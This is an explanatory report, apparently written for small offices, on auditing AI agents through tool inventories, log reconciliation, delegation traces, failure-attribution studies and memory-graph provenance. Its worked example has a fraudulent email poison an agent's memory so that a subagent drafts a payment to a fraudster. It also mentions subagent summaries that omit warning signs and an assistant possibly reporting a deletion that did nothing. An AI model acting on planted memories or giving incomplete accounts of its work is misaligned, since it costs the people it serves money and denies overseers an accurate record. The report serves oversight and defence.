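| Who runs it | The office, on its own computer | A payments company, at a recorded web address |
| Version | 2.3, updated 10 January | Unknown, and the company can change it at any time |
| Permissions | Read all mail | View the account, draft payments |
| Effects | None outside the office | Drafts appear in the bank's approval queue |
| Reason for adding it | To find supplier invoices | To prepare payments for approval |
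| Outside record | The mailbox itself | Bank statement |

The entry for who runs a server needs an address as well as a name, because two servers can have the same name, as the Model Context Protocol specification warns. The recorded permissions should come from the bank's or mail provider's settings, since the server's own description may be wrong. The stated reason for having the server will help the operator decide later whether the office still needs it or whether a new permission fits its purpose.

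An inventory goes out of date as soon as someone connects a server without listing it. Software can help keep it current, because the client already stores its connections in a configuration file. Zhang and colleagues' scanner reads nine formats of these files, and its rules flag servers from unverified sources, broad access to files, and too many servers. A person still has to supply the reason for adding each server.

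### Checking the log against the bank

The last row of the inventory shows where to look for evidence that did not come from the tool server. The operator can check the agent's log against that evidence, just as bookkeepers reconcile their books with the bank's record. The operator is probably better at this than a programmer would be.

| Agent's log | Bank statement | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|
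| One payment | The same payment | Nothing, as far as the log's accuracy goes |
| Draft only, no approval | A payment | The tool did more than its description allowed, or someone paid by another route |
| Success | No payment | The payment failed, or is still waiting |
| No reply, then success on a second try | Two payments | The first call worked and only the reply was lost |

The last two rows need no dishonesty or hidden change. Connections fail, and an agent that receives no answer may well try again.

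Reconciliation would not have caught the Arden fraud, because it checks whether a payment happened as logged, not whether the system should have made it. The log and the bank statement would both show £4,200 going to the new account. To find the mistake, the bookkeeper would need a record from Arden, such as a supplier's statement showing the invoice still unpaid, or she would need to call Arden on a number she already had.

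The operator should also get the bank's record by logging in to the bank herself. If the assistant fetches the statement through the payments server, a fault or deception in that server could affect both of the records she is comparing.

Reconciliation works for payments, orders, sent messages and other effects that an outside party records for its own purposes, but some actions never appear in such records. If the mail server copied the office's correspondence to a stranger, the mailbox might look unchanged. To prevent or detect copying, the operator depends on narrow permissions and on someone who can monitor network traffic.

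### What a scan of agent code can find

To assess how well public agent projects are built, Nian and colleagues used a scan by Agent Audit, a tool three of them had written. The scan covered six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. It produced 617 security findings, of which the scanner rated 269 (44%) as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier.

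About 64% of the findings, or roughly 395, fell under "tool misuse". This category covers weaknesses in code, mainly tools that don't check what the model sends them, rather than observed misbehavior by agents. For example, a payment tool might pass unchecked text straight to a database.

Agent Audit is a static scanner, meaning it reads code without running it. It traces whether outside input can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command on the machine. It follows the input only within a single function and works mainly on Python code. On a test set that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, it found 40 of 42 known weaknesses and raised 6 false alarms. At that rate, about 80 of the 617 findings would be false, though the rate in real projects will probably differ. *AgentLens* (2026) adds that a weakness found by static analysis may never be triggered when the agent runs.

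Nian and colleagues acknowledge that none of this measures auditability. They treat basic security as a precondition and argue that projects that lack it are unlikely to achieve auditability, which is harder. That is plausible where a weakness would let an attacker run commands on the machine that stores the log. For other findings, the connection is weaker than they suggest. A payment tool that checks nothing could still keep a complete record of its calls, and a project with no security findings might not keep a log at all.

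The projects in the sample are also very different from the software a bookkeeper's office would use. Several began as research, and one, Generative Agents, simulates human behaviour. The scan provides no evidence about commercial tool servers, whose code customers usually cannot obtain.

### What the rise in "action" tools counts

To support their case for monitoring agents, Srikumar and Nguyen write that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. An action tool changes something, for instance by editing a file or sending money, whereas a perception tool only reads and a reasoning tool only analyses.

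The figure comes from Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, who collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public tool servers. A language model sorted the tools into the three types, and human checkers agreed with it 81% of the time. Stein measured usage with monthly download counts from two large software libraries, which covered 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth.

So the 65% is a share of downloads, and nobody observed the agents calling the tools. Stein also counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a mail server had three tools for reading and seven for sending, moving or deleting, an office that installed it only to read mail would add three to the perception count and seven to the action count. Only 36% of the tools developers had published were action tools.

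Servers for software development and other IT work account for 90% of the downloads, and servers that run on another company's machines, like the bookkeeper's payments server, are mostly missing from the data. Stein cautions that the data may mainly reflect what developers are trying out. The study also recorded each server's tools on a single date, so its data can't show the changes in individual servers that an operator would worry about.

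The direction of the trend is still believable. Among servers published by registered companies, the action share of downloads rose even more, from 21% to 71%. The number of public servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, although this is a count of servers, not of payments made.

Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These are the hardest tools for an operator to follow from her side of the connection. A log entry for "draft_payment" at least shows what the agent was trying to do, while an entry for a mouse click at some point on the screen does not. If that click sent money, the bank statement may be the only record of it the bookkeeper can read.

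## Who did what when the agent delegates to subagents?

The log entry for the Arden draft names the invoice subagent as the caller of the payment tool. But the bookkeeper wrote her instructions only to the lead agent, which passed the work on to the subagent in its own words.

Delegation usually goes like this:

1. The lead agent writes a brief, which describes part of the task in ordinary sentences.
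2. The software starts the subagent with a fresh context. It contains the brief, the subagent's standing instructions and its tools, and normally none of the lead agent's conversation with the operator.
3. The subagent runs its own loop. It may call tools dozens of times, and the results go into its own context.
4. The subagent writes a final message, often a short summary, and the software passes only that message to the lead agent.
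5. The lead agent continues, and eventually writes its own closing message to the operator.

Separate contexts keep the lead agent from running out of room. They also mean that no single agent has seen the whole task.

### What each handover can lose

A lead agent can leave out a condition when it briefs a subagent. Suppose the bookkeeper writes, "Pay what we owe this week, but ask me if anything about a supplier has changed," and the lead agent tells the invoice subagent to prepare payments for all invoices due this week. The subagent can then follow its brief perfectly and still fail to ask her about a supplier change.

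A subagent's summary can leave out a warning sign. "Payment to Arden Paper drafted, £4,200" is accurate, but it omits that the account number is new, so the lead agent doesn't learn this and can't tell the bookkeeper.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a subagent that handled a phone service knew what format the usernames had to take but did not tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, the logins kept failing, and the task failed. Omissions like this may be hard to spot in a transcript, because a reader has to know what an agent knew to notice what it left out. That could partly explain why poor information sharing was among the rarest labels in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which classified 3,211 failed runs.

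To reconstruct a handover, an auditor needs four things:

| What to keep | What it can reveal | In the Arden case |
|---|---|---|
| The brief, word for word | Whether the lead agent dropped or changed a condition | Whether the brief mentioned changed accounts |
| The subagent's full trace, including the input to each step | What the subagent had in front of it and what it did | It read the new account number from the memory graph |
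| The returned summary | What the lead agent could have known | "Payment drafted, £4,200", with no account number |
| An identifier linking the subagent's run to the step that started it | Which request the work belonged to | The draft belongs to the bookkeeper's request of 2 April |

The inputs in the second row are easy to overlook. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of outputs shows the order in which agents acted but not what information each one had when it decided.

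Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a delegation record that covers the fourth row. It lists the agent that hands over authority, the agent that receives it, the scope of that authority (such as "email.send") and any limits, such as an expiry time. It also includes a trace identifier, shared by all records of the same task, and the identifier of the parent event. Their design puts dialogue between agents, including the brief, in a separate interaction record, so an office that kept only the delegation records would know which agent authorised which, but not what the subagent was asked to do.

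A log can contain every call to models and tools and still miss the handovers between agents. In their review of agent logging, Wang and colleagues therefore treat messages and handovers between agents as a separate criterion from those calls.

### The delegation chain of the Arden payment

With all four items on file, the trace for 2 April might look like this:

| Record | Parent | Who | What happened |
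|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | None | Bookkeeper | Asks the lead agent to pay this week's invoices |
| A2 | A1 | Lead agent | Briefs the invoice subagent |
| A3 | A2 | Invoice subagent | Reads Arden's bank details from the memory graph |
| A4 | A2 | Invoice subagent | Calls the payment tool to draft £4,200 to the new account |
| A5 | A2 | Invoice subagent | Returns the summary "Payment to Arden Paper drafted, £4,200" |
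| A6 | A1 | Lead agent | Tells the bookkeeper that a draft is waiting |
| A7 | A4 | Bookkeeper | Approves the draft |
| A8 | A7 | Bank | Pays £4,200 |

An auditor finds the delegation chain by starting at the payment and following the parent column back. The bank paid (A8) because the bookkeeper approved a draft (A7). The invoice subagent had made that draft (A4) on the lead agent's brief (A2), which came from the bookkeeper's own request (A1).

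The mail subagent's work on 14 March has its own trace. The bookkeeper asks the lead agent to sort the new mail (B1), the lead agent briefs the mail subagent (B2), and the mail subagent reads the false email (B3) and stores the bank details (B4). No record in either trace has a parent in the other.

The two traces help distinguish which agent acted, which was entitled to decide, and which made the mistake. People tend to confuse these when they ask which agent was responsible.

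Record A4 shows that the invoice subagent acted. Software tends to capture this part well. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks and records each tool call before it runs. Its digitally signed records include the full arguments of each call, but they identify only the immediate caller and its session, not the whole chain of callers above it.

The auditor compares each action with the authority behind it to find out who was entitled to decide. The invoice subagent could only draft payments, so the decision to pay was the bookkeeper's, and she made it in A7. But the mail subagent had in effect decided that Arden's bank details had changed when it filed the new ones. It had permission to write to the memory graph, and probably nobody in the office thought of that as permission to redirect money. A delegation record with the scope "write to memory" would show that the mail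 subagent acted within its authority, whereas one with the scope "propose changes to supplier details" would show that it exceeded its authority.

Permissions also change, so the auditor needs the ones in force on 14 March, not today's. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose recording each change separately, with the old permissions, the new ones, what triggered the change and who was responsible. The auditor can then work out the permissions in force at any moment by reading these records in order.

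Deciding which agent has the final say can also improve the work. Cemri and colleagues studied ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, and found that the product officer agent sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive agent's agreement. They changed the workflow to give the chief executive agent the last word, which contributed to a 9.4% rise in the success rate.

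### When two agents err together

It is harder to say which agent made the mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, offer a definition based on what would have happened otherwise. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the new run τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾. The mistake is a decisive error if

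Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.

An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the run's failure into success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

We can apply this rule to Arden by treating the two traces as one long run. Suppose the mail subagent should have filed the new details as unconfirmed, and the invoice subagent should have compared the account number with the one the office had paid before. Either action would have stopped the payment, so both errors are decisive, and the rule selects the mail subagent because its error, on 14 March, came first. The mail subagent is a sensible place to start repairs, but holding it alone responsible is rather arbitrary, since the invoice subagent's omission was just as necessary for the loss.

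Suppose the fraudster had also sent a forged invoice, and the invoice subagent had used the account number printed on it despite the office's rule to use the number on file.

| Which agent's step we correct | Arden as it happened | With a forged invoice as well |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Wrong account | Wrong account |
| Mail subagent only | Right account | Wrong account (from the invoice) |
| Invoice subagent only | Right account | Wrong account (from the file) |
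| Both | Right account | Right account |

In the last column, correcting any single step while the other agent behaves as before doesn't save the payment. By this test there is no decisive error, even though two agents made mistakes and the money was lost.

Zhang and colleagues may avoid this problem, because they say the later steps are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that adjustment also removes the later agent's mistakes, the mail subagent is again the cause. But then almost any early mistake, even a harmless one, becomes decisive as long as the task could still have succeeded at that point.

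Chen and colleagues instead define the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure became inevitable. If a later component has the job of catching an error, the error is not decisive, and responsibility falls on the step that failed to catch it. If the invoice subagent's instructions told it to check changed accounts, the decisive step moves from 14 March to 2 April. If the bookkeeper's approval was supposed to be that check, the decisive step becomes her approval, but holding her responsible would be fair only if the approval screen showed that the account number was new.

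So the same facts can lead to different culprits under the two definitions. The second can't be applied until someone has settled whose job it was to check, so an office should write down that responsibility before anything goes wrong.

Both definitions also assume that somebody made a mistake. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites earlier research on accidents caused by interactions between components that each worked as designed. This may be the best description of the Arden case, where the fault lay in a design that let an email change a supplier's bank details without confirmation. Knowing about that fault is more useful to the bookkeeper than knowing the name of a subagent, because she can have the design changed.

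### How often can anyone find the cause?

Researchers can agree quite well on what kind of failure occurred. Cemri and colleagues developed MAST, a classification of 14 types of failure, from about 150 traces averaging more than 15,000 lines each. The types fall into three groups (poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result). Three experts who applied MAST to the same traces reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given some labelled examples scored 0.77 against the experts, and the researchers used it to label 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems.

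The 0.88 is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts compared labels on only five traces per round, and between rounds they discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. They also agreed only on the type of failure, which is easier to agree on than its cause. Two experts could both label the Arden case "inadequate checking" and still disagree about who should have checked.

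To study what causes failures, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labelling, or nearly half an hour per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

The researchers then had language models, mainly GPT-4o, look for the same answers. The best method for finding the agent gave the model the whole log and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step showed the model one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would score about 21% for agents and 12% for steps, so the models were of some use in finding the agent but nearly useless in finding the step. On the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), the models almost never found the right step.

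The methods worked better on broader questions. In one hand-built system, the whole-log method picked a step within five of the correct one in 43.1% of failures. All three methods correctly identified which of that system's agents caused the most failures. An operator could therefore use such a tool to learn which subagent needs attention, even if she couldn't trust its result for a particular payment.

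Who&When records the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues re-examined its cases and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from the outputs alone. They built another dataset, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems, recording the full input to every step, the tool calls and each system's configuration. They also kept the systems runnable.

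| What the model had to work with | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When: outputs only, best method for each question | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant: outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant: full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant: full trace and the ability to re-run steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant: full trace, but without the correct answer to the task | 59.1% | 26.1% |

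(The Who&When figures average tests with and without the correct answer. The other rows use it unless they say otherwise.)

Fuller traces nearly doubled step-level accuracy. Most of the benefit came from including the inputs to each step. Accuracy fell from 30% to 19% without them, and to 23% when only the system description was missing. This is good evidence for keeping each step's inputs, though it comes from only three systems.

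Re-running the system added less. This method applies the counterfactual definition and involves changing a suspicious step, then running the system again from that point to see whether the outcome improves. For the Arden payment, it would also require a copy of the memory graph as it was on the day of the payment and a bank connection that doesn't move real money.

Even the best result misses the decisive step two times out of three, and early mistakes are the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, accuracy in identifying the step was 52% when the mistake came in the last third of the run and 8% when it came in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early mistakes often show no effect until something later fails. The Arden mistake came nineteen days before the failure, in a different trace. The test runs are also short by comparison. *ReCast* (2026), which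 tests a newer method on 175 of the TraceElephant failures, reports an average of 25 candidate steps per run and a maximum of 59.

Accuracy may be better by now, because the strongest models in Chen and colleagues' comparison (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) are all at least a year old. Better methods also help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a separate program to pick out unusual parts of a trace, then gives those to the language model, which improved accuracy by 11.2% for agents and 7.7% for steps. However, a filter for unusual steps might well miss a mail subagent filing an email, because the subagent does that every day.

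Human disagreement also limits these scores, because the correct answers are human judgements. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the TraceElephant failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent at fault and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds all chose the same point of failure in 73.88% of cases. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models also disagree with each other about the causes of failures, and that failed runs often finish without any error message.

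A bookkeeper who asks a language model which subagent was at fault should treat the answer as a suggestion of where to look. She or a technical helper can then check it against the trace, if one exists.

### When only the text survives

Sometimes only the final text is left, such as when the log has expired or someone has copied an agent's report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called implicit execution tracing to work out which agent wrote which part of such a text.

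The method has to be in place before the text exists. A language model writes one token at a time, and gives every possible next token a score. Each agent has a secret key, and the software uses the key to shift these scores slightly in a pattern that belongs to that agent. The text still reads normally. Later, an auditor with a register of the keys measures how well the token at each position j fits the pattern of each agent a, written xⱼ(a). A single token says very little, so the auditor averages over a window of w tokens:

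f(t, a) = (1/w) · [xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)]

The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch. The auditor's program marks a boundary between two authors where that agent's lead over the others changes sharply.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing from the text alone got fewer than 33% right. The signals did not significantly change the agents' scores on two sets of maths problems.

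Knowing which agent wrote a passage doesn't establish which agent caused a failure. The researchers also removed all agent names from the Who&When transcripts, used the signals to restore them, and then looked for the agent responsible for each failure. Depending on the method, they found it in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the signals and 33% to 54% with the original names intact. The signals therefore recover part of the accuracy lost when names are missing, but the result is still wrong about three times out of four.

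The method would have helped little with the Arden payment. The lead agent wrote the short message that the bookkeeper received, and the mail subagent contributed no text to it, so any signal in it would have been the lead agent's. Copying an account number exactly also leaves little choice of tokens, and so little room for a signal.

Implicit execution tracing recovers the order in which agents' passages appear in the final text, which may not match the order in which the agents worked or how they communicated. It cannot recover a brief, a tool call, a memory entry or an approval. Nian and colleagues' other paper, on auditable agents, adds that such recovery cannot check whether an action followed the rules or repair a record that someone has altered. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge it. The method also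 requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, so an office that uses a hosted model would need the provider to build it in.

### Communication outside the delegation chain

Even the complete trace of 2 April lacks the connection that explains the loss, because a parent identifier records which step started another, but not what information a step relied on. The memory read (A3) and the payment draft (A4) are both children of the brief (A2), but the parent column does not show that the draft used the number from the read, or that the number came from the mail subagent's entry (B4).

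That limitation exists because the record is a tree. Each step in a tree has one parent, but an action can depend on many earlier steps, including steps in other trees. The example records in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft also have a single parent identifier each.

Agents can influence each other through anything they share. Suppose one subagent saves a spreadsheet of supplier details and another opens it an hour later. The log contains "file saved" under one brief and "file opened" under another, so the two subagents appear never to have communicated. If a third subagent edited the spreadsheet in between, the auditor also needs to know which version the second one opened.

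An agent can use one user's information for another user even without an attacker. Nian and colleagues cite research in which this happened when one agent served several users through a shared store. In a bookkeeper's office, an agent could apply one client's payment terms to another client, and each client's trace would look normal.

The remedy is to record a second kind of link. Each time an agent writes to a shared file or memory, the software gives that version an identifier. When an agent reads that version, the software adds the identifier to the record of the read and, if possible, to the record of the action that used it. A3 would then point to B4, and A4 to A3, so an auditor could trace the payment to the false email without searching nineteen days of entries.

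In their survey of execution provenance, Wang and colleagues describe this kind of record as a graph whose nodes are messages, memory items, tool calls and delegation steps, joined by several kinds of link. They list tracing across several agents as an open problem, and none of the benchmarks they reviewed tests whether a system can recover the complete chain.

These links cover only the places the software monitors. If one subagent puts an account number in a calendar entry on an outside service and another subagent reads the calendar a week later, the log may show two tool calls with no link between them. Reducing the number of places agents can both write to and read from leaves an auditor with fewer such connections to guess at.

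## How can an action be traced back to the agent's memory graph?

The Arden payment and the false email are in separate traces, connected only by an entry in the memory graph. To follow that connection, an auditor needs to know how the email became a stored fact, how that fact reached the invoice subagent nineteen days later, and whether it affected what the subagent did.

Memory graphs differ in how much of this they preserve. The Model Context Protocol's *Knowledge Graph Memory Server* (2025) documents a basic one that anyone can connect to an agent. In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe a more elaborate one called Graphiti, the open-source engine behind their company's commercial memory service.

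### How the email becomes a fact

With the basic server, the agent's own model selects what to store. A prompt lists the kinds of information to look for, and the model calls a tool when it finds some. According to a teaching page from VIPS, the model often doesn't use the server at all without such a prompt.

The server holds entities, relations and observations. An entity is a person, company or other thing with a name and a type. A relation links two entities, such as a supplier and its customer. An observation is a short text attached to an entity, ideally with one fact in it. On 14 March, the mail subagent would attach "Bank account ends in 9032" to the entity Arden Paper. If the entity already had the observation "Bank account ends in 4417", both would stay until an agent deleted one.

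Graphiti divides the work into more steps, and a language model does most of them:

1. Save the source. The software stores the original message, called an episode, with the time someone sent it.
2. Find the entities. A model reads the message together with the four before it and lists the people, companies and other things mentioned. It then checks its own list for omissions and inventions.
3. Merge names. The software searches for existing entities with similar names or summaries, and a model judges whether the new one is the same thing. If so, it writes an updated name and summary.
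4. Write the facts. A model expresses each fact as a link between two entities, here Arden Paper and the account ending in 9032.
5. Date the facts. A model works out from the message when each fact started or stopped being true.
6. Settle conflicts. A model compares the new fact with related ones already in the graph. If an older fact contradicts it, the software ends the older fact's validity at the moment the new one begins.

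The last two steps would have helped the fraudster. Graphiti instructs the model to date present-tense facts from the message's own date, so "our account is 9032" would count as true from 14 March. When facts conflict, Graphiti always favours the newer information, so one email would have been enough to mark Arden's real account number as out of date. That policy is sensible for most things people tell an assistant, such as a new office address, but poor where somebody could gain by lying.

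In their survey of execution provenance, Wang and colleagues set a stricter rule. New evidence may invalidate an older item only if it is at least as authoritative as the evidence behind that item. Otherwise, the record should show that the two conflict, and the decision should wait. Under this rule, the invoice subagent would have found two account numbers on 2 April, marked as an unresolved conflict. Such handling is rare. Wang and colleagues rated seven agent memory systems, not including Graphiti, and none fully supported either resolving conflicts or checking memories against evidence.

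### How the fact reaches the invoice subagent

A stored fact has no effect until software puts it into an agent's context. The basic server searches for matching words in names, types and observations. A search for "Arden" would return the entity with both account numbers and no dates, and the invoice subagent's model would have to choose between the two numbers.

Graphiti searches for shared words, similar meaning and closeness in the graph, then ranks the combined results. One of the available ranking methods favours whatever the conversation mentions most often, so a fraudster who sent three reminders could push the false number up the list. In their experiments, Rasmussen and colleagues passed the 20 most relevant facts and entity summaries to the model.

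The invoice subagent would receive a line like this:

*Arden Paper's bank account ends in 9032 (14 March – present)*

The line contains the fact and its dates but not its source. An auditor can follow the graph's link from the fact to the email, but the subagent about to draft a payment can't see that the number came from an email. The start date is a hint, since it shows the account is only nineteen days old. *Beyond Dialogue Time* criticises Zep for ignoring time when it searches, so the old account number might also appear in the results, with its own dates.

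The agent's memory graph keeps changing, so repeating a search a week later may return different results. Wang and colleagues recommend recording the query, the items it returned, the sources and validity of those items at the time, and the later steps that relied on them.

### One fact with and without its history

In the basic server, the complete entry for the false account number would be:

*Arden Paper: Bank account ends in 9032*

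The format, as documented in version 2025.4.25, has no field for where an observation came from or when an agent stored it. An auditor who found this entry on 9 April could not tell whether it came from an invoice, an email or a model's mistake. With provenance, the same fact might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Fact | Arden Paper's bank account ends in 9032 |
| Source message | Email received on 14 March |
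| Writer | Mail subagent (record B4) |
| True from / until | 14 March / no end date |
| Recorded / withdrawn | 14 March / not withdrawn |
| Verification | Nobody has confirmed it |
| Replaces | Account ending in 4417, from an invoice of 12 January |

Graphiti is designed to record a fact's source and both pairs of dates, and to keep a replaced fact in the graph with an end date. The paper doesn't describe a verification status or a field for the agent that stored a fact, so an office would probably have to add them. Rasmussen and colleagues also say their experiments did not examine the links to source messages. The *Context Graph overview* in Zep's product documentation lists source episodes among the things a graph represents.

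An agent using the basic server could write the source into the observation, as in "Account ends in 9032, from an email of 14 March, unconfirmed". This would help only when the model included the source correctly. Wang and colleagues call a link "declared" when the agent itself reports it, and consider it weaker than one that the surrounding software records automatically.

The two pairs of dates answer different questions. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, calls them valid time (when something was so) and transaction time (when the system recorded it). To find out what the assistant had on file on 2 April, an auditor selects the facts for which

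recorded ≤ 2 April < withdrawn

and treats a blank withdrawal date as "not yet". To find out what was true on 2 April, as far as anyone now knows, the auditor uses the other pair:

true from ≤ 2 April < true until

After the bookkeeper corrects the records on 9 April, the first search should return the account ending in 9032, and the second should return the one ending in 4417. She could not get both answers if each fact had only one date.

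But an automatic correction could get the history wrong. Suppose the real Arden Paper writes on 9 April, "Our account ends in 4417." Under Graphiti's documented rules, the false fact would end on 9 April, when the correct one begins. The graph would then show the fraudster's account as Arden's for 26 days, although it was never Arden's. To prevent this, the correction has to state that the old number was right all along, or a person has to fix the dates.

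### Retrieved, influential or justified

Even a perfect link from the email to the invoice subagent's context shows only that the subagent received the fact. Wang and colleagues separate this from two stronger claims, each with its own test:

| Claim | Test | Arden's account number |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieved the fact | Did the software supply it to this step? The log shows this directly | Yes, in record A3 |
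| The fact influenced the action | Would the step have gone differently without it? | Almost certainly, because the draft contains the number |
| The fact justified the action | Taken as true, does it give enough reason for the step? | It depends on what the office requires before paying |

The distinction between retrieving a fact and using it matters because most retrieved facts don't affect the agent's action. If the subagent received 20 items about Arden, including its delivery days and its sales manager's name, a record of retrieval alone would make all 20 look like possible causes of the payment.

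A fact can influence whether a step happens, which the survey calls "trigger", or only how it happens, which it calls "depend-on". The bookkeeper's request led to the payment, and the stored account number determined where the money went. Without the false account number, the office would still have paid Arden that week, but into the right account.

Justification is harder to settle. Under the survey's definition, someone must first state what has to be true for the step to be acceptable and how strong the support has to be. A third party then compares this requirement with the content of the stored fact. Although the fact in the Arden case is false, it supports the payment if the requirement is "the office has an account number on file for Arden", but not if it is "Arden has confirmed this account by phone". Wang and colleagues remark that a false memory can cause an action while supporting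 nothing, which fits the Arden case only under the second requirement.

When the fraud is discovered, the auditor should add the new evidence and mark the stored fact as invalid, but keep the record of its influence, because the agent relied on it to make the payment even though it was false.

The subagent's own explanation, such as "I used the supplier's confirmed bank details", is only another declared link.

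### Running the task again without the fact

The direct way to test whether a fact influenced a result is to remove the fact, run the task again and see whether the result changes. For the account number, one re-run could be quite convincing, because the model is very unlikely to produce the number by chance if nothing else in the context contains it. Replacing the number with an invented one may be even better. If the invented number appears in the new draft, the subagent must have copied it from memory.

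Most influences are less distinctive than an account number. Suppose the graph also contains a note that Arden charges for late payment, and the auditor wants to know whether that note is why the subagent drafted the payment on 2 April instead of leaving it for a week. If the auditor removes the note, runs the task once and gets no draft, that could easily be chance. If the subagent drafts the payment in 80% of runs with or without the note, one re-run in five would produce no draft. And if removing the note lowers the rate from 80% to 50%, half of re-runs would still produce a draft, making the note look irrelevant.

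The auditor therefore has to compare rates over many runs. If p₁ is the share of runs with a draft when the note is present, p₀ the share when it is absent, and n the number of runs of each kind, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n]

With rates of 80% and 50%, this is about 20 percentage points for 10 runs of each kind, 14 for 20 and 9 for 50. The real difference is 30 points, so 10 runs of each kind would leave considerable doubt and 50 would be fairly convincing.

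Testing every retrieved item soon takes a lot of computation. If the agent retrieved 20 items before making a payment, explaining that payment would take 420 runs, made up of 20 ordinary runs and another 20 for each item removed. An office might reasonably test only the items that matter and that it can't check more directly.

The test can also miss a real influence. If the account number appears both as a fact and in Arden's entity summary, removing only the fact changes nothing, because the subagent can still read the number in the summary. The auditor has to find and remove every copy. Graphiti's dates help rebuild the graph as it stood on 2 April for the re-run, but the paper describes those dates only for facts, not for summaries.

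### Where the trail breaks

Summaries are the most common way to lose a fact's origin. After a few months, the summary for Arden might read "Paper supplier on 30-day terms, paid to the account ending in 9032", based on fifteen emails. Graphiti links the Arden entity to the messages that mention it, but the paper describes no link from a phrase in the summary to the message behind it, so an auditor would have to read all fifteen. Graphiti also summarizes whole clusters of related entities, and those summaries are even further removed from their sources. Ding and colleagues note that common methods of condensing memories discard origins by design, so the origins are missing when somebody challenges the result. They propose that a summary can shorten the content but must keep enough of its history for someone to check and revise it.

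Merging can attach a true fact to the wrong entity. Suppose the office also buys boxes from an unrelated company, Arden Packaging, which really does change its bank account. The model that looks for duplicates has been told that two names can refer to the same entity, and it merges the two suppliers. Arden Packaging's new account number then replaces Arden Paper's. The email is genuine and the link to it is correct, but the next payment for paper goes to Arden Packaging. Anyone who follows the source link to the email can catch the mistake, because they will see Arden Packaging's name. Undoing the merge takes more work, since somebody has to go back to the sources and sort the facts between the two suppliers.

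Matching only identical names, as the basic server does, can split one company into two entities, such as "Arden Paper" and "Arden Paper Ltd". The bookkeeper might then correct the account number on one while the invoice subagent reads the other.

Deletion can fail without anyone noticing. When an agent asks the basic server to delete an observation that doesn't exist, the server returns no error. If the model words the observation slightly differently from the stored text, the deletion will presumably do nothing, and the assistant may still tell the bookkeeper that it has removed the false details.

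Even a successful deletion may leave the number in Arden's summary, a spreadsheet or a saved context. Ding and colleagues argue that a deletion should reach every summary, search index, cached prompt and other record derived from the item, whereas memory systems typically edit only the main store. Graphiti's links run in both directions, so the bookkeeper could start from the false email and find every fact that came from it. If the email also gave a "new" phone number for Arden, she would want to know that before calling the number on file to confirm the bank details.

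She should also be wary of deleting the false fact, because she may need to show her bank what was on file on 2 April. It would be better to mark it as withdrawn and stop agents from retrieving it, unless someone has a right to have their information erased. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent record of origins makes erasure harder, and found that researchers have not reconciled the two.

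### Graph, text file or vector store

An office can also keep an agent's memory in ordinary text files or in a vector store. A vector store holds passages of text, each with a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. To search it, the software turns the query into an embedding and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest.

| | Text file | Vector store | Memory graph |
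|---|---|---|---|
| What a person can read | Everything, in the order it was written | The passages, but not the numbers used to find them | Short facts, grouped by person or company |
| Finding everything about Arden | Search for the name | Ask for similar passages, without knowing what the search missed | Open the Arden entity |
| A likely problem | Old and new details both remain in the text | An outdated passage ranks first | A model extracts a fact wrongly or files it under the wrong name |

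VIPS describes the basic server's graph as easy to audit and edit by hand but not searchable by meaning. The claim that it is easy to audit is fair because the whole graph is in one plain file, and a bookkeeper could probably understand "Bank account ends in 9032" without training. But she would see only what the agent stored, not whether it was right. Graphiti also uses embeddings to search, so it can be as hard as in a vector store to see why one fact came up and another didn't.

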